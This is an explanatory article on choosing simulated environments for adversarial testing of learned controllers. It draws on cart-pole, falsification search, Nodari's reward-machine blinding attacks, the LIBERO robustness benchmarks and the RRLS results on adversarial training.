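# Choosing benchmark environments for adversarial testing of learned controllers

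## Adversarial testing and the environment it runs in

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes observations of a system and outputs actions to steer it. Researchers mostly call these functions policies, and engineers train them to drive cars, make robots walk, run chemical plants and play video games. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs, disturbances or opponents that make a controller fail. Testing this way with real cars or aircraft would be slow and dangerous, so nearly all of it happens in an environment, which is a simulated system with its states, dynamics, starting conditions and reward. Researchers compare methods on a benchmark, which is one or more environments with a fixed task and score. The choice of environment limits what anyone can conclude from the test.

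### The control loop

Cart-pole is a standard small example in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling over. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page documents the version in the software library Gymnasium. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the controller must push left or right with a fixed force, and it earns a reward of 1. A run starts with all four state values drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step lasts 0.02 seconds in OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation with matching constants, so a full 500-step run lasts ten simulated seconds.

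The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide shows the control loop in a few lines of code. The program resets the environment and reads the first observation, then repeatedly picks an action and advances the simulation by one step until the run ends. The guide's example picks actions at random, and a learned controller replaces the line that does this.

Such an environment is formally called a Markov decision process, which Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, write as ⟨S, A, R, T⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In cart-pole, S contains all possible quadruples of numbers, A has two actions, R is always 1, and T assigns probability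 1 to the next state given by the laws of motion. A policy π maps each state to an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts π by trial and error to raise the expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

The four parts do not include the state in which a run starts. This state matters little in ordinary training, but a tester often has more to gain from it than from any of the four parts.

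### What the adversary may change

The adversary in these tests is normally a search program that can change only what the tester allows. The mildest option is to let it choose the starting state. Mazouni and Gotlieb define a test case as setting the environment to an initial state, letting the controller run, and checking whether the run ended in failure. In cart-pole, a tester can widen the starting range when resetting the environment and leave everything else as it was in training.

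Changing physical parameters goes further, because it changes T itself. Cart-pole's parameters include gravity (9.8), the mass of the cart (1.0), the mass of the pole (0.1) and half the pole's length (0.5). With a longer pole, the same push in the same state leads to a different next state. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) put all such uncertainties into one list of parameters, w, and search over it. The list may include friction, the weather and the behaviour of other agents.

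An adversary can also interfere during a run. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort this interference by where it enters the control loop. It may corrupt the observation, so that the controller receives a pole angle of 1° when the true angle is 3°. It may corrupt the action before it reaches the motors. Or it may act on the environment, through a gust of wind or a change in the robot's build. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) treat all the interference in a run as one disturbance trajectory, with an entry for each time step, and point out that the space of such trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Even if each cart-pole step allowed only a gust from the left, a gust from the right or no gust, a 500-step run would have more than 10²³⁸ possible trajectories.

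Other agents can also disrupt a controller. Gu and colleagues include a robot task in which a second arm gets in the way of the first. The adversary may also be a learned policy, as Interconnects' *Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes. For a robot that moves objects onto a conveyor belt, the adversary would set the pile of objects and the speed of the belt, and its reward would be the negative of the robot's reward.

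Adversaries with the same power can do very different amounts of damage depending on how they use it. Gu and colleagues used a large language model to choose false observations for the controller of a simulated four-legged robot, and performance fell further than it did under random noise from the same range.

If the adversary has no limits, though, a failure carries no information. Suppose the adversary may start the cart-pole with the pole leaning at 11.9° and falling outwards at one radian per second. Within one step the pole turns by roughly another degree and passes the 12° limit, whichever way the controller pushes. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, notes that in general it is almost always possible to force a failure. One remedy, which Corso and colleagues set out formally, is to assign a probability p(x) to each disturbance trajectory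 x and search for the failure with the highest p(x), so that the search favours plausible failures.

Another remedy is to check whether the task could be solved at all. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, give each test task to an independent planning program as well as to the controller. If the planner finds a safe route and the controller does not, they attribute the failure to the controller. If the planner finds none, they attribute it to the environment. In one of their examples, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava. The sampler may put lava on any number of tiles, from none to all, so some grids have no solution. The planner searches only to a fixed depth, so it may fail on a solvable task, and a few real controller errors could be wrongly attributed to the environment.

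### The falsification loop

Falsification is the most formal version of adversarial testing. The tester writes the requirement in a logic that a computer can evaluate and searches for an input that makes the system violate it. What guides the search is the robustness value, a number for how far a run is from violating the requirement, with negative numbers for violations. (The everyday sense of robustness, withstanding disturbance, is a different thing.)

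*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) assembles a benchmark of nine industrial systems, one of which is adaptive cruise control. In this system, a car must keep at least the safe distance from the car in front throughout a 50-second run. The robustness value of a run is the lowest value of the actual distance minus the required distance, because the rule must hold at every moment. With made-up figures, if the gap at the worst moment is 33 metres and the required distance is 31, the value is +2 and the run passes. If the lead car brakes harder and the gap shrinks to 27 metres when the required distance is 30, the value is −3 and the run fails.

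The search then goes as follows.

1. Propose an input. In cruise control this is a pattern of acceleration and braking for the lead car. The first few proposals are usually random.
2. Simulate the controller in the environment with that input and record what happens.
3. Compute the robustness value of the recorded run.
4. If the value is negative, stop and return the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise use the values collected so far to propose a new input, and go back to step 2. Give up when the test budget, the allowed number of simulations or amount of computing time, runs out.

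A yes-or-no verdict would give step 5 no guidance until a run failed. With a number, the search program can treat a run at +2 as more promising than a run at +15 and try inputs close to it. Search methods differ mainly in how they use these values. A random baseline ignores them, while hill-climbing methods move from one input to a nearby one with a lower value. Ghosh and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far. For every untried w, the model gives a predicted value m(w) and an uncertainty σ(w), and the next simulation uses the w with the lowest m(w) − √β·σ(w). This expression is low where the model predicts danger or where its uncertainty is high, and a larger constant β gives more weight to the uncertainty.

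A requirement with several parts needs rules for combining their values. In the scheme that Ghosh and colleagues follow, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, "A or B" takes the larger, and "not A" flips the sign. This causes a problem when the parts are measured in different units, as in cart-pole. If the pole reaches 11.5° in a run and the cart reaches 2.0, the margins are 0.5 degrees and 0.4 units of track. The combined value is therefore the cart's 0.4, although the pole is at 96% of its limit and the cart is at only 83%. A search that lowers this value will start by pushing the cart closer to its limit. Corso and colleagues note that the variable with the larger magnitudes can dominate robustness values, and that rescaling helps only if the range of each variable is known in advance. The way a tester writes the requirement therefore affects which failures the search is likely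 to find.

A controller may still be able to fail even if the testing budget runs out with no violation found. Ghosh and colleagues say that random sampling cannot rule out failures. Their own method can do so only under assumptions about how smoothly the outcome varies with w.

### Five things behind every result

Song and colleagues ran four search methods against several cruise-control systems, allowing each search up to 300 simulations. Because the searches involve chance, they repeated each one 30 times. The falsification rate is the fraction of those 30 runs that found a violation. One controller was traditional, built on a model of the two cars. The other three were neural networks, named here after their training algorithms.

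| Search method | Traditional | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Nelder–Mead | 3 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| CMA-ES | 16 | 0 | 16 | 9 |
| Simulated annealing | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SOAR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Searches out of 30 that found a violation of the safe distance, from Song and colleagues.*

The results in the TD3 column depend on the search method. TD3 is easily the worst of the four controllers under the first method and ties with the traditional one under the second, while the third finds no failures in it. Someone who had run only SOAR would report that all four are safe. The results also depend on the budget. Simulated annealing's one success against the SAC controller took 272 simulations, so it would have had none with a budget of 250.

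Every number in such a table also depends on the adversary's powers, though these are less visible. Here the adversary controlled only the lead car's acceleration, so the counts don't cover fog, worn brakes or a faulty distance sensor. Results also depend on how often the adversary may act. In the four-legged robot experiment of Gu and colleagues, false observations every 100 steps did more harm than false observations every 500. The environment supplies the physics and the rule itself, so giving the simulated car weaker brakes could change all sixteen cells.

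A robustness result is always relative to a controller, an environment, the adversary's powers, a search method and a budget. "The controller is robust" is short for something like "this controller, in this simulator, against a lead car that may accelerate and brake within these bounds, did not fail in any of 30 CMA-ES searches of 300 simulations each". The line between the environment and the adversary's powers is partly a matter of convention. A cart-pole with a longer pole may count as a new environment or as one setting of a parameter that the adversary controls. Either choice is fine if the test report gives the range of pole lengths.

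### Three claims from one experiment

Researchers use experiments of this kind to support three quite different claims, and they ask different things of the environment.

Adversarial testing can be used to argue that a particular controller is safe. The environment then stands in for the place where the controller will work, so fidelity, or how closely the simulator reproduces the real system, matters most. Corso and colleagues describe two grounds for declaring a system safe: testers have explored the possible disturbances adequately and found no failure, or they have estimated the probability of failure and it is below an acceptable threshold. Both require the simulator's disturbances to match those that occur in the real system, and the second also requires their probabilities. A single environment can be enough if it is the right one. The track in Gymnasium's cart-pole environment is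 frictionless, so a controller that never drops the pole there may well drop it on a real track.

Fidelity matters much less when the claim is that one test method finds failures better than another. The environment has to contain failures that are hard enough to find that a good method can do better than a poor one. The comparison also needs several environments and a random baseline, which is easy to leave out. In 2022 Pang and colleagues introduced MDPFuzz, a test method that mutates starting states and favours those that lead to unfamiliar behaviour. On four use cases, it found more failures than a version without that preference. Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original code, rewrote the method, and added three use cases and random testing. In most cases the simpler version now did better than the full method. They concluded that the preference for unfamiliar behaviour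 did not lead to more faults.

The last claim is that a training method yields robust controllers. Testing it requires the most variety, because the claim covers controllers that nobody has trained yet and tasks that may not be in the benchmark. Gu and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate such methods in one-off environments, which may be narrow or overfitted to the method, so their benchmark offers more than sixty tasks. It also matters whether the disturbances were present in training. In Gu and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot, performance fell quickly as random noise increased, especially when the controller had trained without noise. Training against the same disturbances used in the test gives a method an advantage, so a comparison means little unless researchers say which methods had it. They should also report nominal performance, which is how well the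 controller does its task when nobody is trying to make it fail, because a driving controller can avoid hitting the car in front by never moving.

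## The argument against both very simple and very complex environments

A tester who picks a very hard environment may end up attacking controllers that never learned their task, but may learn little about real use from a very easy one. Nodari (2023) makes this argument when explaining his choice of environments in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on sabotaging controllers that rely on a reward machine, which splits a task into stages.

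### The premises

Nodari's argument has three premises.

1. If a controller has not learned its task, an attack on it looks stronger than it is, because the controller would have failed in many of the runs anyway.
2. Complex environments take more computing time for both training and testing, so the tester can run fewer experiments.
3. Very simple environments are poor stand-ins for the places where people will use such controllers.

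He concludes that a test environment should be neither highly complex nor excessively simple.

The hardest point to dispute is that an untrained controller's own failures obscure the effect of an attack. In a made-up example, a controller fails in 70% of runs without an attack and in 80% with one. A tester who reports only the 80% makes the attack look eight times as harmful as it was, since it added just 10 points. Subtracting the 70% corrects the figure, but even a perfect attack could add only 30 points, so strong and weak attacks become hard to tell apart. Nodari therefore required every controller to succeed consistently, in about the fewest steps possible, before attacking it.

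Computing time mattered to him because his experiment was large. He tested 51 controllers, each under 35 conditions (one without an attack and 34 with), and ran each condition 1,000 times, for a total of about 1.8 million runs. If each run took one minute, a single machine would need more than three years to finish them. He could have done fewer runs, but the results would have been less precise. A measured failure rate of 10% has a standard error of about one percentage point with 1,000 runs and over nine points with ten.

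Nodari gives no measure of when an environment is too simple, and the threshold depends on what the tester wants to claim. A small grid is enough to show that an attack can disable a certain kind of controller, but not to estimate how often the attack would work on a warehouse robot.

### Poor proxies and overfitting

Nodari criticizes simple environments as poor proxies for real use. People often give overfitting as the reason to avoid them, and there is separate evidence that they cause it, but Nodari does not make that claim.

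An environment is a poor proxy if it lacks features that matter in real use. Overfitting happens when a controller, or a method for training or testing controllers, adapts to accidental details of an environment and does worse once those details change. An environment can have either problem without the other. If a tester draws a new pole length and cart mass for every cart-pole run, a controller can't succeed by memorising one set of values, but the tester still learns little about driving. An accurate simulation of one road junction is a good proxy for that junction, but a controller trained only there may memorise the timing of the traffic lights.

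The remedies differ too. Randomly varying the environment makes it harder to memorise but doesn't add missing features such as other road users or worn brakes. Adding those features makes the environment a better proxy, but a controller can still memorise it if every run is the same.

Nodari comes close to discussing overfitting only once. In all his environments, each move has a 10% chance of a random outcome, partly to make it harder for a controller to memorise a path to its goal.

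### Reward machines and blinding attacks

In cart-pole, the reward depends only on what is happening at the moment. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a task where it also depends on earlier events. A controller moves around a 12-by-9 grid and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a cell marked as the office, but only if it has already picked up coffee from a coffee machine.

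A reward machine keeps track of the missing history. It is a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and Nodari writes it as (U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ). U is the set of states in which the task continues, u₀ is the starting state, and T is the set of states that end the task. At every step, a separate program, the labelling function, detects events such as "reached the coffee machine" and outputs them. If the machine is in state u and the output contains the events σ, then δᵤ(u, σ) is the next state and δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward.

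The controller uses the machine's state along with its ordinary observation. Nodari's controllers have a separate neural network for each state, so if the machine is in the wrong state, the wrong network chooses the actions.

A blinding attack deletes events from the report, σ, before it reaches the reward machine. The attacker can delete any of these events but cannot add others. If the report is "in room 3, button pressed", the attacker can delete the button press, and the machine stays in the state where the button still needs pressing. In a more powerful version, which Nodari calls a hallucination attack, the attacker can also invent events. He assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with training and only wants the controller to fail.

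Nodari tested three forms of blinding. Random blinding deletes events at randomly chosen steps. It can also represent a faulty sensor, and Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* that robot sensors are seldom perfect. In event-blinding, the attacker watches the controller at work, then picks a target to hide, preferring events that occur in many runs but early and infrequently in each. Edge-blinding hides events only when they would trigger a chosen transition of the reward machine, so the attacker must also know the machine's current state. In event- and edge-blinding, the attacker can hide the target every time it appears or only during its first unbroken series of appearances. Nodari also tried versions in which the hiding starts at a random time.

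### Why Nodari chose three small grid worlds

Nodari wanted partially observable environments, in which the controller sees only part of the state. Real tasks are often partially observable, so this makes a small environment a somewhat better proxy for them. It also makes the reward machine more useful, because the machine's state can preserve information that the controller can no longer see. If the controller hardly needed that memory, attacking it would probably achieve little.

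Nodari first considered an existing memory benchmark. *POPGym* (Morad et al., 2023) offers 15 partially observable environments that need little compute, and many of its baseline models finish training in under two hours on one consumer graphics card. It also generates levels at random to prevent overfitting. Nodari rejected it because its tasks require a kind of memory that reward machines handle badly, not because of compute or overfitting.

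*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) describes two of these tasks. In one, the controller watches a shuffled deck of cards and must then reproduce the sequence. In the other, it turns over face-down cards to find matching pairs. A reward machine stores information only in its current state, so to remember a sequence it needs at least one state for every possible sequence. Ten different cards can come in 3,628,800 orders, although a list of ten numbers could record any of them.

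Nodari also complained that research on partially observable tasks had no standard benchmarks. Testers now have more options. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) introduces tasks that each have a fully observable and a partially observable version, which helps testers work out how much of a controller's difficulty comes from missing information.

Nodari chose three grid worlds that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2019. All three use the same map, in which a hallway connects three rooms, and the controller sees only the room it is in. Nodari ended every run after 500 steps.

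In Cookie World, the controller must press a button in one room to make a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, then find and eat it. In Keys World, two closed doors block the way to the goal. The two keys are in two randomly chosen rooms, and the controller can carry only one at a time. In Symbol World, the controller reads an instruction in one room that tells it which of three symbols to collect and where to collect it (one room, the other room, or either), so there are nine possible instructions. Collecting a wrong symbol ends the run with a reward of −1.

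These environments had practical advantages. The tasks were not trivial, since standard algorithms with a neural-network memory had failed to solve them in a reasonable number of training steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues had published training results that Nodari could compare with his own. The reward machines were also easy to interpret. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) shows three machines for the cookie task that give identical rewards but have different states. At least one of them records enough history that a controller needs only the current observation and the machine's state. Nodari gave his controllers machines with this property, so a badly designed memory was unlikely to be the cause if they failed.

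He took both the environments and the settings of his neural networks from the inventors of the technique, which helped him confirm that training had worked. He does not discuss the drawback, which is that a technique that suited only these environments would have looked just as good.

He also concedes that the environments are probably too simple to be good proxies for real applications, and that their tasks are so similar that they may not cover every situation an attacker could face.

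### What happened in the experiments

For each environment, Nodari trained ten controllers normally and ten with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress towards the goal. All the controllers for Cookie World and Symbol World learned their tasks. In Keys World, nine of the ten normally trained controllers had not learned a good policy after a million training steps.

When Nodari first tested these ten controllers without any attack, they succeeded in only about 30% of runs. Most had learned to push against a wall from certain cells in the hallway. During training, the learning algorithm replaced one action in ten with a random one, which helped free them, but they had no such help in the tests. Nodari discarded nine and kept the one that had learned properly. Had he kept all ten, they would have failed in about 70% of runs even under an attack that did nothing. That is higher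 than the 66% failure rate that one of his most efficient attacks caused in the controller he kept.

Parac and colleagues ran into a similar problem in WaterWorld, a continuous environment in which a ball must touch other balls in a given order of colours. One of the methods they compared does not account for sensor noise. On the hardest task it failed even with perfect sensors, which they attributed to its learning step timing out. Its failure on that task with noisy sensors therefore does not show how noise affects it.

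The controllers that Nodari went on to attack all succeeded in 100% of runs when nobody interfered. Under attack, their failure rates varied enormously.

| Attack | Cookie World | Keys World | Symbol World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blinding, 50% of reports | 11.7 / 11.9 | 59.1 / 63.6 | 0 / 0.01 |
| Random hallucination, 50% of reports | 54.8 / 50.5 | 80.9 / 79.2 | 7.1 / 7.2 |
| Event-blinding, every time | 80.0 / 20.5 | 100 / 95.2 | 70.1 / 47.4 |
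| Event-blinding, first series only | 70.0 / 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 39.5 / 0 |
| Edge-blinding, every time | 100 / 100 | 100 / 57.3 | 11.6 / 11.5 |
| Edge-blinding, first series only | 0 / 0 | 66.4 / 4.3 | 0 / 0 |

*Percentage of runs that failed, without / with reward shaping, from Nodari. The first Keys World figure in each cell comes from a single controller.*

The structure of the tasks explains much of the variation. In Cookie World, edge-blinding hid the report that the controller had pressed the button. The controller never succeeded when the attacker hid every report, but when the attacker hid only the first series, it could step away and press the button again, and it never failed. In Symbol World, each of the nine instructions triggers its own transition, so an attacker who blocks one transition can spoil only about one run in nine, or 11%.

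In event-blinding, the attacker's selection rule picked the report that the controller was in a particular empty room, and hiding that report could trap the controller there. In Keys World, the ordinary controller apparently stayed in the hallway for all 500 steps. The first series of reports therefore never ended, so hiding it was as harmful as hiding every report.

Given these differences, the concession that the tasks are too alike seems only partly right. The map and the movements are the same, but the reward machines differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Against ordinary controllers, edge-blinding applied every time did better than event-blinding in Cookie World (100% versus 80%) but far worse in Symbol World (12% versus 70%). If a study had used only one of these environments, its ranking of the two attacks would have depended on which one it used.

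The Keys World results for ordinary controllers need more caution than the rest, as Nodari says, because they come from one controller. He scored each attack by the formula 0.5√F / (R + 0.5), where F is the failure rate and R is the share of reports that the attacker altered. A high score means the attack does a lot of harm and is hard to notice. The highest scores in the thesis, about 0.81, come from attacks on this controller that altered fewer than 1% of the reports. When the attacker hid only the first series, edge-blinding scored 0.81 against this controller and 0.21 against the ten controllers with reward shaping. With only one ordinary controller to compare, we can't tell whether shaping made those ten more robust or the surviving ordinary controller was unusually fragile.

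Parac and colleagues used more varied environments in their later work on sensor noise. They ran each grid task on five sets of ten randomly generated maps, with random starting positions, and added WaterWorld, where positions and speeds are continuous. Random maps make memorising harder and reduce the dependence on one layout. They do less to make the environments good proxies. WaterWorld, in which a ball floats among coloured balls, is still very different from a working robot.

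### Limits on both sides, but no best level

Nodari's premises rule out environments at both ends without identifying a best one in between. Suppose that complexity were a single number c. Let a be the most complex environment that the training method can master, b the most complex one that the budget allows, and r the simplest one that resembles real use closely enough. An acceptable environment must then satisfy

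r ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

The premises don't favour the middle of this range of complexity. A tester who wants to know how a controller will behave in service has reason to choose the most complex environment, while one who wants to compare 35 conditions with many runs each may prefer the simplest. To calculate the best level, the tester would have to decide how many runs a given gain in realism is worth, and Nodari doesn't attempt this.

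The range of acceptable environments can also be empty. Nodari considered Keys World and the other two environments too simple to be good proxies, yet ordinary training failed in Keys World nine times out of ten. If every more realistic environment is at least as hard to learn, no environment is acceptable for controllers trained in the ordinary way.

Nodari responded by adding reward shaping, which moved a above Keys World, and by keeping the one ordinary controller that had succeeded. Shaping changed the kind of controller under test, and discarding the other nine left a sample of one, chosen for its success. Neither step made Keys World a better proxy. A tester with an empty range has to change something other than the environment, by training better controllers, finding a larger budget or making a narrower claim that needs less realism.

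A strict success requirement also pushes testers towards easy environments. Nodari required near-perfect performance because he wanted to study optimally trained controllers, but controllers in real use sometimes fail without any attacker. A tester who accepts a 95% success rate, and reports it beside every result, can use harder environments, and an attack could still lower that rate substantially.

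Complexity is hard to reduce to a single number. Symbol World has the largest reward machine of the three, with 11 states against 8 for Keys World and 5 for Cookie World. Yet its controllers finished in 18.6 steps on average, against 65.0 in Keys World and 35.8 in Cookie World, and only Keys World was hard to learn. The card tasks in POPGym take little compute to simulate, but they are impractical for a reward machine and have little in common with factory work. An environment can be too hard in one respect and too simple in another, in which case moving to "medium" complexity would not help. It makes more sense to ask which features are needed to test the claim and how much harder each one makes the experiment. For example, hiding the contents of the other rooms adds a common real-world difficulty to a grid world without making its movements any harder to simulate.

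## How fixed and simple environments lead to overfitting

People often blame simple environments for overfitting, which can happen to a controller, to an adversary and a defence, or to a whole research field. A controller can memorise the layout of its training environment or exploit quirks in the simulator. An adversary and a defence can become so tuned to each other that neither works against a new opponent. Researchers can keep whichever methods win on their field's shared benchmark, even if those methods do badly elsewhere.

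### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of a controller's overfitting is the generalisation gap. This is its average score in the environments used for training minus its average score in unseen ones:

G(π) = η_train(π) − η_test(π),

where η is the expected sum of rewards in a run.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports scores from which we can compute the gap. One of its five tasks, Walker2d, rewards a simulated two-legged figure for walking forward. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues trained 12 controllers with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and tested each in 20 runs. They then repeated this with random noise added to the motor commands during training.

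| Noise in the test | Trained without noise | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,678.8 | 3,596.5 |
| 0.2 | 2,096.3 | 3,044.0 |
| 0.4 | 919.7 | 1,951.5 |

*Average score in Walker2d with noisy motor commands, from Zhao and colleagues.*

Controllers trained without noise scored 919.7 at a noise level of 0.4, which is 75% below their original score of 3,678.8.

Overfitting doesn't account for all of this loss. Walking with unreliable motors is harder, so even an ideal controller might score less. But at least some of the loss was avoidable, because the controllers trained with noise did better. At a noise level of 0.4, they scored 1,031.8 points more than the others, recovering 37% of the loss. At 0.2, they recovered 60% of the loss at that level.

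Both scores in the formula also need to come from the same procedure. The controllers trained without noise averaged only 3,128.6 during training, probably because PPO randomly varies the actions during learning. Subtracting their noise-free test score from that figure would give a negative gap.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between testing a controller on new cases from the same distribution, such as new starting positions in a familiar maze, and testing it under domain shift, where the distribution itself changes, as when the robot is made heavier. A controller that does worse on new cases from the same distribution has probably memorised the old ones, but one that does worse under domain shift may be facing a harder task.

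### Controllers that memorise

If every run starts in nearly the same state and follows the same laws, a fixed sequence of actions may be enough to succeed. A controller that has learned such a sequence can act without sensor input, which engineers call open-loop control.

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) reports signs of overfitting in four popular movement tasks that run on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The controllers received camera images of the robot. Replacing the floor in these images with videos of driving cars changed performance little. The researchers suspected that the controllers were ignoring the images, so they replaced the entire images with random noise and trained again. PPO and another algorithm, A2C, learned to move as well as before.

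A controller that ignores its observations would badly distort an adversarial test. Corrupting the observations wouldn't affect it, so the tester would record perfect robustness. An unexpected push might still knock the robot over, because the controller wouldn't notice that anything had changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking the benchmark by training with pure noise in place of observations. If the scores stay the same, success in the task is no evidence that a controller uses its sensors.

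More recent evidence comes from robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. These learned controllers take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output movements. Developers commonly compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks released in 2023.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are almost copies of its training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal are the same, and only the objects' starting positions differ slightly. A model can therefore score well by replaying movements from its training.

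In one set of altered tasks, the salad dressing was removed, but the model still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When a tin of alphabet soup was put there instead, the model picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". Three models that had scored above 90% on the original benchmark failed almost completely when objects moved or tasks changed slightly, with some scores falling to zero. Two of them, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded when the target object was moved by more than 0.2 units. The newer π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with changed positions, it succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

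Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, changing one aspect of the tasks at a time.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average drop, all ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 | 40 |
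| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 | 30 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 | 30 |
| Instruction wording | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 | 25 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 23 |

*Success rates in percent for four of the models, and the average drop in percentage points, calculated from the results of Fei and colleagues.*

π0 scored 94.2 on the unaltered tasks but only 6.6 from a new starting pose, a drop of 87.6 points. The original scores did not predict this sensitivity. UniVLA scored within a point of π0 on the unaltered tasks, but it did far better than π0 from a new starting pose and far worse with noisy images.

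The small drops need as much scrutiny as the large ones. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when the researchers reworded its instructions, largely because its actions depended little on the instructions. When they deleted the instructions altogether, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero, and models often carried out the original task instead.

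OpenVLA-OFT tolerates changed lighting because it has a second camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less with the lighting. With the main camera blacked out, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in roughly 43 to 67% of runs, but with both cameras blacked out they almost always failed. Fei and colleagues had to remove an input altogether to tell whether a model was robust to changes in it or was ignoring it.

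Newer models have closed much of the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 98.2% of runs on the original LIBERO and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5. The remaining gap is 10.4 points, although these figures come from the model's own developers. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. Results also depend heavily on which alterations are tested. π0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus as a whole, yet it failed in most runs when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. Some benchmarks now include the comparison with unaltered tasks in the score. For example, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each model's performance changes from its own result on those tasks.

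### Adversaries and defences tuned to each other

In adversarial training, the controller learns to raise its score while an adversary learns to lower it. The goal is a controller whose worst case is as good as possible:

max over π of min over p ∈ P of J(π, p).

Here p is one version of the environment's physics, J(π, p) is the expected score of controller π in that version, and the uncertainty set P contains every version the adversary may choose.

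The controller meets only the disturbances its adversary produces. If the adversary has learned to push a walking robot from the left, the controller may learn to lean left and then fall over when pushed from the right. A score against that adversary would overstate the robot's robustness. The adversary has specialised too, so if it fails to disturb a different robot, that is only weak evidence that the other robot is robust.

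An attack can also look stronger than it is because the tester developed it on a fragile controller. This may have happened in Keys World, where Nodari kept only one ordinary controller.

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions, using six MuJoCo tasks with published uncertainty sets. In the hardest set for the two-legged walker, friction ranges from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), the mass of the torso from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and the mass of a thigh from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93). Other sets apply forces between −3 and 3 to parts of the robot's body. To test a controller, the suite divides each range into evenly spaced values, runs the controller on every combination of them, and records its worst and average scores.

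The bounds are worth checking before use. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the published range for the torso's mass ends at 3.0, but the normal mass is 3.53, so a test over that range never includes the robot at its normal mass.

Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five of the tasks, with ten random seeds each. TD3 is a standard algorithm with no defence. Domain randomisation draws new physics for every training run but has no adversary. RARL trains the controller against an adversary that disturbs the physics. In NR-MDP, the robot carries out αa + (1 − α)ā, a mix of the controller's action a and the adversary's action ā. M2TD3 trains an adversary to pick the physics in which the controller is predicted to do worst.

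| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no defence) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |

*Scores averaged over five tasks, from Zouitine and colleagues. The scale sets TD3 to 0 and M2TD3 to 1.*

RARL improved worst-case performance but reduced average performance. The reduction came from three tasks, and in the other two RARL also beat TD3 on average. NR-MDP did worse than no defence on both measures.

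When the RARL and NR-MDP controllers faced the adversaries from their own training, the order reversed, and NR-MDP scored higher in four of the five tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, NR-MDP scored about 10,990 and RARL about −74. Someone who saw only these scores would probably choose NR-MDP, the method that did worst across the range of physics.

The NR-MDP controllers could have done this because they had become tuned to their opponents, but NR-MDP's adversary may also have been weaker, or practice against disturbed actions may be poor preparation for changes in mass and friction. RARL's lower average could also come from excessive caution. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these scores because the two adversaries had different powers. A better test would be to freeze a trained controller and train a new adversary against it, with the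 same powers as the old one. If the new adversary did much more damage, that would show the controller had adapted to its old opponent.

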